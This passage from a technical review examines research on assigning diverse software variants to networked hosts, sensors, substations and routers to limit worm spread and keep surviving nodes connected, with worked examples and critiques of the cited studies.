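O'Donnell and Sethu found that hybrid algorithms tolerated attack better than any single strategy. According to Jackson, the attacker could not tell whether the targeted host was about to flip or to swap. This probably matters because the two methods require opposite claims from the attacker. To make a blue host flip to red, a malicious neighbour has to hide its own red software so that red seems rare. To make the same host swap, the neighbour has to offer red, because two hosts that both claim to run blue have nothing to exchange.

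Mixing the methods helps only if the attacker cannot find out which one comes next. If a host sends one kind of request before a flip and another before a swap, a malicious neighbour can choose a lie that suits the method. Even without this information, an attacker who always prepares for a flip will be right some of the time. Mixing therefore slows a patient attacker but does not by itself stop one. O'Donnell and Sethu concluded more broadly that designers should introduce diversity at every level of a system, including the scheme that distributes the diverse software.

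### Router networks and the epidemic threshold

In 2005, O'Donnell and Sethu looked beyond e-mail worms and studied how placement affects the epidemic threshold, the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate below which an outbreak dies out. One of their two test networks was an Erdős–Rényi random graph, and the other came from the part of the internet that uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. They took the IPv6 network's links from the Border Gateway Protocol, through which the routers of different network operators exchange information about which destinations they can reach. In these simulations, mentioned in the previous section, random placement raised the threshold and planned placement raised it further.

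The likely size of these gains depends on the network's shape. Where hosts have similar numbers of links, random placement of *k* variants multiplies the threshold by about *k*, but a hub reduces this gain. For the hub with 100 neighbours, the estimated threshold 1/λ is 0.1 in a monoculture. Random placement of four variants leaves about 25 neighbours matching the hub, so λ falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold only doubles. Planned placement prevents any spread with just two variants. Networks of internet operators usually have a few members with very many links, so planning should matter more there than in the Erdős–Rényi graph.

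Colour flipping also guarantees a minimum threshold, because the eigenvalue λ never exceeds the largest number of same-variant neighbours that any host has. If every host has *d* links, colour flipping leaves each with at most *d*/*k* same-variant neighbours, so the threshold is at least *k*/*d*, which is *k* times that of the monoculture.

O'Donnell judged assignments by the epidemic threshold and by two simpler measures, the number of same-variant edges and the number of separate islands. Two assignments can score the same on both simpler measures but differ greatly in how far a worm spreads. Suppose one assignment of 1,000 hosts leaves 500 matching pairs, and another leaves a hub with 500 matching neighbours and 499 hosts that match no neighbour. Both have 500 same-variant edges and 500 islands, but a worm that starts at a random host infects two hosts under the first and about 250 on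 average under the second. The epidemic threshold is 1 for the pairs but about 0.04 for the hub.

### Taking account of neighbours' links

To weight each match by the neighbour's number of links, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues define a *local conflict index* for each host *u*:

LCI(*u*) = sum of *d*(*v*)^β over all neighbours *v* that run the same variant as *u*

Here *d*(*v*) is the number of links neighbour *v* has, and the designer sets β. A host with a conflict picks the variant that makes its index smallest. With β = 0, every match counts as one, so the method is ordinary colour flipping.

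Suppose a host has three neighbours and must choose between red and blue. One neighbour runs red and has 50 links, and the other two run blue and have three links each. With β = 0, the host chooses red, because red gives it one match instead of two. With β = 1, red has an index of 50 and blue an index of 6, so the host chooses blue. This gives it one more match but keeps it out of the well-connected neighbour's island. A negative β steers hosts towards matches with hubs.

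The paper leaves open whether the process always converges, and how fast. The first question can be partly answered by assigning each same-variant link a penalty equal to the product of *d*^β for its two ends. When a host *u* switches, the total penalty changes by *d*(*u*)^β times the change in the host's own index. Since a host never chooses a larger index, the total never rises. If hosts switched only when their index fell, the process would always stop, as ordinary colour flipping does. But because hosts choose randomly between equally good variants, the software on individual hosts may keep changing, as on the ring of five. With β = 1, a same-variant link between two hubs with 50 links each adds 2,500 to the total penalty, while one between two hosts with three links each adds 9.

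In the simulations, the number of turns per host grew roughly with the logarithm of the network's size when there were enough variants for a proper colouring, and roughly in proportion to the size when there were fewer. Useful flips cannot explain that growth when β = 0. With 15 links per host and three variants, random placement leaves about 2.5 same-variant edges per host in a network of any size, and every useful flip removes at least one. The other turns must leave the number of same-variant edges unchanged, and in many of them a host may be replacing one variant with another that is no better. A defender who pays for each installation would benefit from limiting such changes.

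Garcia-Lebron and colleagues also tried the method on a real e-mail network from the University Rovira i Virgili in Spain. Its largest connected part has 1,133 users and 5,451 links, with an average of 9.6 links per user and a maximum of 71. They measured the largest same-variant island, because a low share of same-variant links does not rule out a large island. Their procedure left much smaller islands than random placement, and a few variants were enough to break the network into small islands.

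A rough calculation suggests why random placement does badly on this network. The number of links per user roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the connections were otherwise random, the user at the far end of a link would have about 17 further links on average, and random placement would need more than 17 variants to prevent large islands. Hosts that compare variants with their contacts can use far fewer variants, because each host removes matches with its own contacts.

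The evidence for weighting is less clear on this network than on the artificial one with pronounced hubs. With more than four variants, the largest island tended to be smallest when β was close to zero. Yet the paper reports that β = 1 did better than β = 0 for a wide range of variant counts, and it does not explain how the two findings fit together. The paper's index also does not account for whether a host's contacts are linked to each other. In an e-mail network many of them are, and if five colleagues all write to one another and there are only four variants, at least two of them must run the same one.

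Garcia-Lebron and colleagues assume that all hosts report truthfully, but weighting would make false reports more powerful. Suppose a blue host has ten honest red neighbours with five links each. With β = 1, their weights add up to 50. One malicious neighbour that claims to run blue and to have 1,000 links outweighs them all, and the host switches to red. Without weighting, the attacker would need 11 malicious neighbours. A designer who uses weights therefore needs a way to check the link counts that hosts report, or a limit on any one neighbour's weight.

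### A colouring game for power substations

*A Diversity-based Substation Cyber Defense Strategy utilizing Coloring Games* (Touhiduzzaman, Hahn and Srivastava, 2018) drops the assumptions made so far that every host is equally important and every variant equally secure. The paper is about electrical substations, where power lines meet and equipment switches and transforms the current. In December 2015, an attacker broke into a Ukrainian substation, opened its circuit breakers and caused a blackout. Firewalls, virtual private networks (VPNs, which encrypt traffic between sites) and login systems protect substations from such attacks, but if many substations use the same product, one exploit can let an attacker into all of them.

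In their model, each of these protective programs is a player in a game, and the available software packages are the colours. Each package has a strength. In the smaller of two test cases, green has a strength of 10, blue 8, red 6, purple 4 and yellow 2. Each player also has a vulnerability score, which is the likelihood of an attack through that type of program multiplied by the effect on the grid of losing its substation. The model multiplies each player's vulnerability score by its package's strength. A player's payoff is the sum of the absolute differences between its own result and each neighbour's.

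In the game, the most critical players choose first and get the strongest packages. Each player must choose a package that differs from those of its neighbours, and the rounds continue until all have done so. Touhiduzzaman and colleagues describe the result as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and state that every such equilibrium is a proper colouring.

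An equilibrium is not always a good assignment. Under strict colour flipping, the ring of four that runs red, red, blue, blue is also an equilibrium, since no host gains by switching alone. The payoff in the substation game does not guarantee a proper colouring either. Suppose two linked players have vulnerability scores of 0.1, and each also has two neighbours with scores of 1 that run green. A low-scoring player increases its payoff by making its result as different as possible from those of its critical neighbours, so both players do best with yellow, the weakest package. The separate rule that neighbours must differ prevents this match.

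Touhiduzzaman and colleagues tested their game on the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus systems, standard models of electricity grids in which a "bus" is a point where lines, generators or consumers connect. They compared it with three other colouring methods. A greedy method colours the players with the most links first. A sequential method goes through the substations in order, picking packages at random and checking for conflicts. In the randomised method, all players pick at random, and those that conflict with a neighbour pick again. The study doesn't show how much colouring improves on purely random placement, because even the randomised method continues until no neighbours match.

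They simulated an attack on substation 2 of the 14-bus system by an attacker able to break any package with a strength of up to 8. The attack cut off 5 megawatts of demand under the game's assignment, 16.7 under the sequential one, 129.2 under the randomised one and 140.4 under the greedy one. These figures are weak evidence about diversity, because the attacker can break four of the five packages and differences among those four present no obstacle. The attack stopped under the game's assignment because the neighbouring players ran green, the only package that the attacker could not break. An assignment does well in this test by putting the strongest package in the most important places.

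For the 118-bus system, they also reported how far an attacker could spread with exploits for different numbers of packages. The security index in the table is the sum of the players' payoffs, and a higher value is meant to indicate a safer grid.

| Method | Packages used | Security index | Spread with exploits for two packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring game | 3 | 9.65 | a few low-impact substations |
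| Randomised | 5 | 8.9 | none |
| Sequential | 3 | 8.5 | connected substations |
| Greedy | 2 | 7.2 | entire network |

The game has the highest index, but the randomised method better contains an attacker with two exploits. It uses five packages instead of three, so two exploits cover a smaller part of the grid. It is fairer to compare the game with the sequential method, because both use three packages, and there the game contains the attack better. The index is a doubtful guide, since it rises with the difference between neighbours' scores, which a player can sometimes increase by choosing weaker software. In one of the five attacks on the 14-bus system for which the paper lists the index, the greedy method also scores higher than the game, contrary to the paper's claim that the game does best in every case.

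When packages differ in quality, an order of choice is a useful addition. The hosts whose loss would do the most harm should get the best packages, and the remaining hosts can then choose among packages that their neighbours do not run. But a substation cannot work out its place in that order from its neighbours' reports, because Touhiduzzaman and colleagues calculate the harm from power-flow simulations of the whole grid. These simulations require the kind of central map that colour flipping was meant to avoid. This requirement adds little work for a utility that owns its substations and already has such a map, but e-mail users have no comparable way to agree on whose machine matters most.

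## Sensor networks: colouring areas instead of devices

Wireless sensors that monitor a forest or a border relay their readings to one another by radio. They are cheap and lack the hardware and operating systems that protect programs on larger computers, so a buffer overflow is at least as dangerous in a sensor as it was in the database engine that Slammer attacked. Yang, Zhu and Cao (2008), in *Improving sensor network immunity under worm attacks*, warned that an attacker might take over an entire sensor network by sending a single packet. Since a sensor's radio reaches only the sensors nearby, a planner can work out the contact network from their positions, without a record of which ones communicate. But each sensor has too many neighbours for every linked pair to run different variants. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the field into square cells, gave every sensor in a cell the same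 variant, and gave neighbouring cells different variants.

### Too many neighbours for four variants

In their tests, they scattered 10,000 sensors over one square kilometre and used four variants. At this density, a sensor with a 30-metre radio range has about 28 others within range on average.

Even one sensor with 20 neighbours makes a proper colouring with four variants impossible. Splitting the circle around that sensor into six equal wedges puts at least four of the neighbours in one wedge. Two sensors in the same wedge are never further apart than the radio range, so these four and the sensor at the centre are all linked to one another and need five different variants.

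Random placement of four variants gives the average sensor about seven matching neighbours. In an Erdős–Rényi random network, large islands appear once hosts average more than one matching neighbour. Networks of scattered points also have such a limit, as *The geometry of the giant component of random geometric graphs* (2026) recounts. It is higher because a sensor's neighbours are mostly neighbours of each other, so many links lead back to sensors that the worm has already reached. The exact value is unknown, but *Topological data analysis of continuum percolation with disks* (2018) cites a numerical estimate for overlapping discs that corresponds to about 4.5 matching neighbours per sensor. Four variants leave the average well above that, and random placement would need at least seven variants to prevent large islands.

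Colour flipping guarantees only that a sensor with 28 neighbours runs the same variant as at most seven of them, which is too weak to rule out a large island. In the tests, both random placement and colour flipping left an island of nearly 2,500 sensors, almost all of those running one variant.

### Cells wider than the radio range

Suppose the field has 100 cells, each 100 metres wide and containing about 100 sensors. Cells alternate between red and blue in odd-numbered rows, and between green and yellow in even-numbered rows. Any two-by-two block of cells then contains all four variants, and a cell of another variant always lies between one red cell and the next.

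A red sensor at the edge of its cell is therefore at least 100 metres from the nearest red sensor in another cell. Its radio reaches 30 metres, so the worm cannot cross the gap. If the cells were only 25 metres wide, the sensor could transmit across the cell in between and infect a red sensor on the other side, so the cells must be wider than the radio range.

A square grid needs four variants, because four cells meet at each corner and sensors in diagonally opposite cells can reach each other. With a range of 30 metres, about ten pairs of sensors can do so across each corner. A chessboard pattern of two variants would give both sensors in each of these pairs the same variant.

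With cells 100 metres wide, about three quarters of all links in this assignment join sensors running the same variant, compared with one quarter under random placement. Yet the largest island has about 100 sensors instead of nearly 2,500, because the same-variant links all lie inside the cells. A procedure that counts matches, such as colour flipping, would destroy this arrangement, because a sensor in the middle of a red cell has about 28 neighbours, all red, and would switch at once.

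Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Defending Sensor Worm Attack Using Software Diversity Approach*, nevertheless chose to minimise the number of links between sensors running the same variant. That aim makes sense where sensors are sparse enough that having few such links keeps the islands of matching sensors small. In a field as dense as the one in Yang and colleagues' tests, it favours placing variants at random over assigning them by cell.

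The number of matching neighbours does matter for slow worms. Cells limit how far a worm travels but do little to slow it. Suppose the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate is 0.1. Under random placement, an infected sensor with seven matching neighbours passes the worm to about 0.7 others before someone repairs it, so the outbreak tends to die out. In a cell 100 metres wide, a sensor has about 21 matching neighbours and passes the worm to about two others, so the worm can persist in that cell indefinitely.

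The barrier can also fail if the sensors relay packets over several hops, as they do in many networks. If a worm in a red cell can address a packet to a distant red sensor, the blue sensors between them may forward it without being vulnerable to it. The contact network then includes pairs of sensors with no direct radio link, so the distance between cells gives no protection. Most sensor traffic is local, so packets addressed to distant sensors might look suspicious, but detecting them requires monitoring.

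### Misplaced sensors

Sensors dropped from an aircraft do not land exactly where the planner intended. A red sensor that lands in a blue cell may come within range of red sensors on the far side, and a worm can then use it as a stepping stone. Yang and colleagues estimate the danger with the formula

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*m*²)

*m* is the number of sensors in each cell, and *p*₀ is the probability that a given sensor from one cell lands within range of a given sensor from another cell with the same variant. Two cells have *m*² such pairs, so the probability that no pair is in range is (1 − *p*₀)^(*m*²), and *p* is the probability that at least one pair connects the cells.

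With 100 sensors per cell, there are 10,000 pairs of sensors between two cells, so even very rare accidents can connect them. If *p*₀ is one in 20,000, *p* is 0.39. If *p*₀ is one in 10,000, *p* rises to 0.63.

The formula somewhat overestimates the risk, which gives a designer a margin of safety. It treats the pairs as independent, but a single sensor that strays far usually comes within range of several others, so the connections are concentrated on fewer pairs of cells. It also counts two strays that meet in the middle of a blue cell, even if neither can still reach its own cell.

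One connection between two red cells only doubles the loss, but the serious danger is a chain of connected red cells across the whole field. Such a chain appears abruptly as *p* increases, at a value called the *percolation threshold*. Yang and colleagues found this threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 in their simulations, close to what theory predicts. On an unlimited square grid where each cell can connect only to its four nearest counterparts, the threshold is exactly 0.5, and connections between diagonal counterparts lower it. A field of 100 cells has only 25 of each variant, so the change is more gradual than on an unlimited grid.

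The designer must therefore make the cells wide enough to keep *p* below the threshold. Wider cells contain more pairs of sensors, which raises *p*, but they also put more distance between cells of the same variant, and *p*₀ falls much faster than the number of pairs grows. However, a worm that infects a wider cell takes over more sensors.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 sensors on one square kilometre with a radio range of 30 metres. It assumes that landing errors follow a normal distribution in each direction, and the values of *p* are approximate.

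| Standard deviation of landing error | Cell width | Sensors per cell | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 40 m | 16 | 0.7 |
| 10 m | 50 m | 25 | 0.25 |
| 50 m | 200 m | 400 | 0.9 |
| 50 m | 250 m | 625 | 0.25 |

With errors of 10 metres, widening the cells by 10 metres takes the network from well above the threshold to well below it. Once *p* is safely below the threshold, widening them further achieves little and makes each infection more damaging.

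### What the tests show

With Yang and colleagues' method, the largest island had about 200 sensors, roughly a twelfth of the size left by random placement and colour flipping. In their simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected 3.2 per cent of the sensors after ten time units in one case and 4.76 per cent in another, compared with 25 per cent under random placement. Each of the four variants runs on a quarter of the sensors, so 25 per cent was the most the worm could infect.

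The infection figures and the island sizes do not describe the same situation. Outbreaks of 3.2 and 4.76 per cent are 320 and 476 sensors, but a worm with one exploit and one starting point can't infect more than one island of 200. Either these outbreaks started in more than one place or the islands were larger in those runs. The infection figures show planning reducing the damage by a factor of five to eight, which is a safer estimate of the benefit than the twelvefold difference in island size.

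The comparison is fair in that both methods use four variants, but four is too few for random placement to work well. The average sensor is left with seven matching neighbours, above the limit of about 4.5. With seven variants the average would fall to about four and the largest island would shrink sharply, although islands can still be sizeable so close to the limit. A defender who can easily produce more variants therefore has less reason to plan where each one goes.

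The number of infected sensors also doesn't show where they are. Random placement loses a quarter of the sensors, but they are spread evenly, and the average sensor still has about 21 uninfected neighbours. With cells, 200 infected sensors at this density can leave a patch about 140 metres across with no working sensors. The patch matters little for measuring average temperature, but for detecting people who cross a border, it may be worse than losing a quarter of the sensors everywhere, especially if the attacker chose the cell.

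The number of sensors an attacker can take with two exploits depends on which two colours they target. On the grid of 100 cells, red and blue alternate along a row, so exploits for both take one row of ten cells, or about 1,000 sensors. Red and yellow meet at every corner, so all the red and yellow cells form one island, and exploits for both take about 5,000 sensors. With random placement, any two exploits would take about 5,000. The planner can therefore place the two variants most likely to share a flaw side by side in rows or columns, never diagonally.

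### Searching for a pattern that is already known

Yang and colleagues assign variants to cells by backtracking search, which goes from cell to cell and gives each one a variant that its neighbours do not have. If no variant fits, the search returns to an earlier cell and tries another variant there. They describe this procedure as polynomial, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cells.

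That is true only if the search never has to backtrack. It then compares at most four variants with at most eight neighbours for each cell, so the total work is proportional to the number of cells. If it does have to backtrack, it can take exponential time, as expected for a problem that is NP-complete in general.

The search can take a very long time even on a square grid. Suppose it fills the grid row by row with randomly chosen variants, and the first row begins red, blue, green, red. The cell below the blue one touches red, blue and green, so it must be yellow. The cell below the green one touches blue, green and red, so it must be yellow too. But these two cells are next to each other, so the search has to change one of the first four cells. If it always revises its latest choice first, it works back through the rest of the first row before it reaches them. Each cell in the rest of the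 row has three possible variants, so the search may have to try up to 729 versions of it on a grid ten cells wide, and about 2.5 trillion on a grid 30 cells wide.

This grid needs no search, because repeating a two-by-two block of cells, with red and blue above green and yellow, gives a proper colouring of a grid of any size. A sensor can find its variant by checking whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. The pattern also works for a field with an irregular outline, because leaving out cells never creates a conflict. The flaw in the paper's claim about running time therefore doesn't weaken the defence. A search would be useful only if the areas themselves had irregular shapes, such as valleys or the rooms of a building.

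### How much depends on knowing positions

With perfect placement, cells could be just over 30 metres wide and contain about nine sensors. Judging by the table, they would contain about 25 sensors with landing errors of 10 metres and about 625 with errors of 50 metres. The islands of 200 sensors in Yang and colleagues' tests fall between those two sizes. Random placement leaves nearly 2,500 sensors in an island whatever the errors are, so the advantage of planning falls from more than a hundredfold to about fourfold as errors grow from zero to 50 metres. If sensors land anywhere in the field regardless of where the planner aimed them, planning is no better than random placement.

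However, the planner does not need to know where each sensor lands. If a crew loads all the sensors for one cell with the same variant and drops them together, most of them only need to land near the right place. A replacement sensor added later gets the variant of its cell, and no existing sensor has to change, whereas a colouring of individual sensors might need repairs after every addition.

Sensors that can measure their position after landing could avoid the problem of stray landings. Each would work out which cell it is in and run that cell's variant. Only measurement errors would then lead it to run the wrong variant, and these may be much smaller than landing errors. But each sensor would have to store all four variants or receive one by radio. Cheap sensors have little storage, and an attacker could try to interfere with a radio download or send false position signals.

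Sensors might even form areas without coordinates. A few could act as centres, and every other sensor could join the centre it reaches in the fewest radio hops. These areas would have irregular shapes, so colouring them might require a search and more than four variants. They would also have to be wide enough that no radio link spans a whole area. But each sensor would need to store only which area it belongs to and which variants the surrounding areas run.

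## Keeping the surviving routers connected: when neighbours should match

The owner of a sensor field loses mainly the sensors that a worm infects. A network of routers can lose far more, because routers forward other machines' traffic, and a working router is of little use once all its neighbours have failed. A faulty upgrade or a scanning worm can make every router with the same software variant fail at once. Rearranging the variants doesn't change how many routers fail, but it can determine whether the surviving ones can still reach each other. Keeping them connected often requires neighbours to run the same variant.

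### Two goals on a ring of six

Alternating red and blue around the ring of six confines a link-following worm to one host and leaves the other five connected. But if all the red hosts fail together, every blue host loses both its neighbours, so the three survivors cannot reach one another. If the three red hosts are adjacent instead, the three blue hosts stay connected when the red ones fail, but the worm can infect three hosts.

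With two variants, this conflict exists in every network. When the red hosts fail, only the blue hosts and the links between them remain. The survivors can then communicate only within the blue islands, which are the same groups that a worm with an exploit for blue could infect. Any placement that makes these islands smaller therefore also splits the survivors into smaller groups.

A third variant helps because the survivors then run two different variants, and the links between the two groups keep the survivors connected without helping a worm that has only one exploit. In the last row of the table, each host is also linked to the hosts two places away, so it has a direct link to every host except the one opposite.

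| Network | Variants in order round the ring | Largest island | Survivors if red fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | red, blue, red, blue, red, blue | 1 host | three single hosts |
| Ring | red, red, red, blue, blue, blue | 3 hosts | one group of three |
| Ring | red, blue, green, red, blue, green | 1 host | two pairs |
| Ring | red, red, blue, blue, green, green | 2 hosts | one group of four |
| Ring with extra links | red, blue, green, red, blue, green | 1 host | one group of four |

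In large random networks, the conflict exists but is mild. The earlier example had 10,000 hosts, with four links each on average, and three variants. If the variants are placed at random and one fails, about 6,670 hosts survive with an average of 8/3 links each. By the equation used earlier for the largest island, about 91 per cent of them remain in one connected group. In a proper colouring, all of a host's links lead to the other two variants, so it loses half of them on average when one of those variants fails. The survivors then have an average of only two links each, and about 80 per cent of them stay in one group. Shrinking the largest island from 1,500 hosts to one therefore cuts off about 770 more survivors from the main group when a whole variant fails.

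### Which neighbours should match

The conflict is sharpest for the hub with 100 neighbours. If the hub runs one variant and all its neighbours run another, a link-following worm can't spread, but if either variant fails, no two survivors can communicate. Suppose each variant fails independently with a probability of 0.1. A neighbour that runs different software from the hub can reach it only if both variants work, which has a probability of 0.81. The probability rises to 0.9 if the neighbour runs the same software as the hub. For connectivity alone, every neighbour should therefore match the hub, which makes the network a monoculture.

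Diversity helps when there is more than one route. Suppose two clients can communicate over either of two routes, each with two routers, and the red and blue software variants each fail independently with a probability of 0.1. If one route runs only red and the other only blue, the clients lose contact only when both variants fail, which has a probability of 0.01. If each route has one red router and one blue router, the failure of either variant breaks both routes, and the probability of losing contact rises to 0.19. Routers that depend on each other should therefore run the same variant, and it should differ from the one on the routers that can replace them.

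### Removing a colour from a provider's network

Caballero, Kampouris and colleagues (2008), in *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, studied this problem in the networks of internet service providers. They modelled a failure as the removal of a colour, where every router running one implementation loses all its links. The planner cannot prevent the loss of those routers and can only limit how many others lose their connection because they depended on the failed ones.

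Caballero and colleagues' main measure is the size of the largest connected group of surviving routers, as a share of all routers, including those that failed. A network of three routers that loses one and keeps the other two connected scores two thirds. They remove each of the *k* implementations in turn and report the average and minimum scores. Since each router fails in exactly one of the *k* cases, neither figure can exceed 1 − 1/*k*. A fully connected network reaches this limit in both when each implementation runs on the same number of routers.

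An assignment with a high average can still leave most of the network disconnected when one implementation fails. Caballero and colleagues describe an assignment of two implementations on Abilene, a non-commercial backbone network, with an average of 0.5, the highest possible. But most of the routers run the same implementation, and if it fails, only 18 per cent of the network stays connected. Because nobody knows in advance which implementation will fail, they look for assignments that score well on both the average and the worst case.

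In an earlier and longer version of the study, Caballero and colleagues (2007) describe ten methods of assigning implementations to routers. One group ranks routers by importance, measured by their number of links or by the number of shortest paths that run through them, and assigns the implementations in rotation down the ranking. Another finds, for each router, the router with the most similar set of neighbours and gives the two routers different implementations. These methods did about as well as random placement, probably because they too scatter each implementation across the network.

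*Region colouring*, which divides the network into contiguous regions and runs one implementation in each, did better. When an implementation fails, the damage stays in one region, and routers elsewhere rarely depend on that region to reach each other. On the network of a large, unnamed provider with a few hundred routers, region colouring had a clearly higher average than random placement whenever there were fewer than 14 implementations.

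The regions need to be similar in size. On a 604-router map of the Sprint network, a method that looks for densely linked clusters put 546 routers on one implementation and 58 on the other. If the implementation on the 58 routers fails, 82 per cent of all pairs of routers can still communicate, but if the other fails, fewer than 1 per cent can. A method that aims for equal regions divided the routers into groups of 309 and 295, and about a quarter of all pairs can still communicate whichever implementation fails. That is close to the best possible, because half the routers form only about a quarter of all pairs.

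Each region should also be in one piece. With five implementations, the equal-size method split one region of the large provider's network into two parts, and the minimum score dropped. If one of these parts lies between another region and the rest of the network, its failure isolates routers that would otherwise survive. Running the method again and allowing slightly unequal regions fixed the problem. One run on a network of 960 routers took a few seconds, so repeating it is quick.

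Most of the tested networks scored close to a fully connected one. The exceptions were Abilene, which has only 15 links among 12 routers, and Exodus, which appears from its map to have few alternative routes between places. Some of the maps, including those of Sprint and Exodus, came from probes sent by outsiders and contain errors.

### Better use of eight implementations

A provider can't run every implementation on every router. Backbone routers, which carry traffic between cities, may need different software from access routers, which connect customers. Providers also install many important routers in pairs, with both members linked to the same neighbours. Caballero and colleagues therefore extended region colouring to give each type of router its own set of implementations and to put different implementations on the two members of each pair. If every backbone router belongs to such a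 pair, two implementations are enough to keep the backbone connected when either one fails, because one router in each pair keeps running and has the same links as the one that failed.

The large provider already used eight implementations, but two of them ran on more than 90 per cent of its routers, and the backbone used only two. The table compares the provider's own assignment with region colouring.

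| Assignment of eight implementations | Average score | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own | 0.713 | 0.055 |
| Regions, any implementation on any router | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Regions, separate implementations for backbone and access routers | 0.855 | 0.760 |
| Upper limit, 1 − 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

In the provider's own assignment, the failure of one backbone implementation could leave only 5.5 per cent of the routers in the largest connected group. The more realistic form of region colouring raises this figure to 76 per cent without any new software. Placement accounts for only part of the gain, because the new assignment also changes how many routers run each implementation. The table doesn't show how much the provider would have gained by evening out those numbers and placing the implementations at random.

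Caballero and colleagues conclude that the provider needs only five implementations, two for the backbone and three for access. These give an average of at least 0.75, close to the limit of 0.8, and a minimum of at least 0.5. An operator who cannot accept losing half the network in the worst case would need more implementations.

One of their rules for access routers seems to work against their measure. The rule applies when the implementations for backbone and access routers might share failures. If an access router's backbone neighbours all run one implementation, the rule gives the access router a different one. But the access router loses its connection when those neighbours fail, whatever it runs. Different software exposes it to an additional failure, as with the hub's neighbours, so the access router should run the same implementation as its backbone neighbours if it can.

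The study also leaves out capacity. The surviving routers may be connected but too congested to carry the traffic. A group of them without a link to another provider also cannot reach the rest of the internet, so Caballero and colleagues suggest placing the routers that connect to other providers in different regions. They argue that redistributing existing software might cost relatively little, because the provider already trains staff for all eight implementations, but they had no data to estimate the cost.

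In one idealised kind of network, random placement is enough to keep a fixed share of the routers connected, however big the network is. Each new router in this model links to at least two existing ones, and is more likely to link to those that already have many links. Caballero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bollobás and Riordan that such a connected group remains if more than 14.6 per cent of the routers survive at random. When one of two randomly placed implementations fails, about half survive. The hubs that make random placement poor at stopping worms therefore help to keep the survivors connected. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the connected share is large, and the model describes links between whole providers better than links between the routers of one provider.

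### When several variants can fail

Removing one colour at a time ignores the possibility that attackers break two variants in the same period. In 2013, Newell, Obenshain and colleagues allowed for this in *Increasing Network Resiliency by Optimally Assigning Diverse Variants to Routing Nodes* by giving each variant a probability of compromise and assuming that the compromises are independent. They had been building a cloud service across data centres around the world and wanted to run a few different operating systems on its routers. They called their work the first to study how the placement of variants on routers affects a network's resilience, but Caballero and colleagues had published a study of this five years earlier.

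In their model, an attacker who breaks a variant takes every router that runs it, wherever the links are. Clients, which are the machines that use the network, can communicate if some path between them avoids all compromised routers. This assumes a routing protocol that can find such a path even while compromised routers misbehave. The measure is *expected client connectivity*:

expected client connectivity = sum over all sets of compromised variants of (probability of that set) × (share of client pairs still connected)

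Newell and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of three clients, which form three client pairs. The blue variant has a 0.1 probability of being compromised, and the yellow variant has a 0.15 probability. The researchers compare two assignments of these variants to the routers, keeping the links the same.

| Compromised variants | Probability | Pairs connected, poor assignment | Pairs connected, good assignment |
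|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow only | 0.135 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue only | 0.085 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected client connectivity | | 0.838 | 0.957 |

If every router ran yellow, the weaker variant, the result would be 0.85. The poor assignment of two variants is worse than the weaker variant alone because most of its connections depend on both variants working.

No assignment can score higher than the probability that at least one variant survives. With blue and yellow this limit is 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.985. To reach it, the routers of each variant must connect all the clients without help from the other variant. This requires large same-variant islands, which a defence against link-following worms is meant to prevent. A link-following worm could usually take every router of the variant it exploits, but the model already assumes that the attacker gets them all.

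### Finding the best assignment

Newell and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment of variants to routers is NP-hard, even with two variants. For networks of moderate size they used an integer program, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. The program has one variable for each pair of router and variant, equal to 1 if the router runs that variant and 0 if it doesn't. Each router must run exactly one variant, so exactly one of its variables is 1.

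The rest of the program counts connected clients by modelling flow through the network. For each client and each set of compromised variants, the client sends out as much flow as it can. Every other client can absorb at most one unit, working routers pass on everything they receive, and compromised routers carry nothing, so the amount sent equals the number of other clients the sender can reach. The program weights each amount by the probability of that set of compromises and looks for the assignment with the largest total. With ten clients and three variants, there are 10 × 2³ = 80 flow problems, all using the same assignment.

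The main test used the map of a commercial cloud network with 20 routers in different data centres, plus ten added clients, each linked to three routers. The red software variant had a 0.2 probability of compromise.

| Assignment | Expected client connectivity | Expected share of client pairs disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Blue on every router | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best with two variants | 0.985 | 0.015 |
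| Best with three variants | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Greedy method, three variants | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Best of 100,000 random assignments | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Average of the random assignments | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| Worst of the random assignments | 0.751 | 0.249 |

Adding red cuts the expected disconnections to a fifth, even though it is the weakest of the three variants. In the best assignment, each variant connects all ten clients by itself, so clients lose contact only if an attacker breaks all three. Each client must therefore link to at least one router of every variant.

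In Newell and colleagues' results, half the random assignments scored above 0.937, so most beat the 0.9 that blue achieves alone, but the worst fell below the 0.8 that red would achieve alone. This only partly supports the claim in their introduction that random placement is in many cases less resilient than running the best single variant everywhere, and occasionally less resilient than running the worst one. A defender who places variants at random will probably gain something, but risks doing worse than a single variant would. The defender also gives up most of the possible benefit, since random placement leaves on average 23 times as many client pairs disconnected as the best assignment.

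Trying many random assignments is a poor way to find the best one. In a 2015 extension of the study, Newell and colleagues estimated that a random assignment has about a three-in-a-billion chance of being optimal. There are about 3.5 billion ways to place three variants on 20 routers, so about ten of them would be optimal.

The greedy method is much faster than the integer program. For each pair of clients and each variant, it calculates how many unassigned routers would have to run that variant to connect the pair through that variant alone, and how much this would raise expected client connectivity. It then makes the assignment with the largest gain per router and repeats. An assignment that uses few routers leaves more free to connect clients through other variants.

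On the cloud network, the greedy method took 0.38 seconds, compared with 396 seconds for the integer program. The greedy assignment keeps all ten clients connected if only blue or only yellow survives, but if only red survives, two clients lose contact with the rest. This happens because the method places the two stronger variants first and leaves too few routers for a complete red network. The expected loss is small because the probability that only red survives is 0.012.

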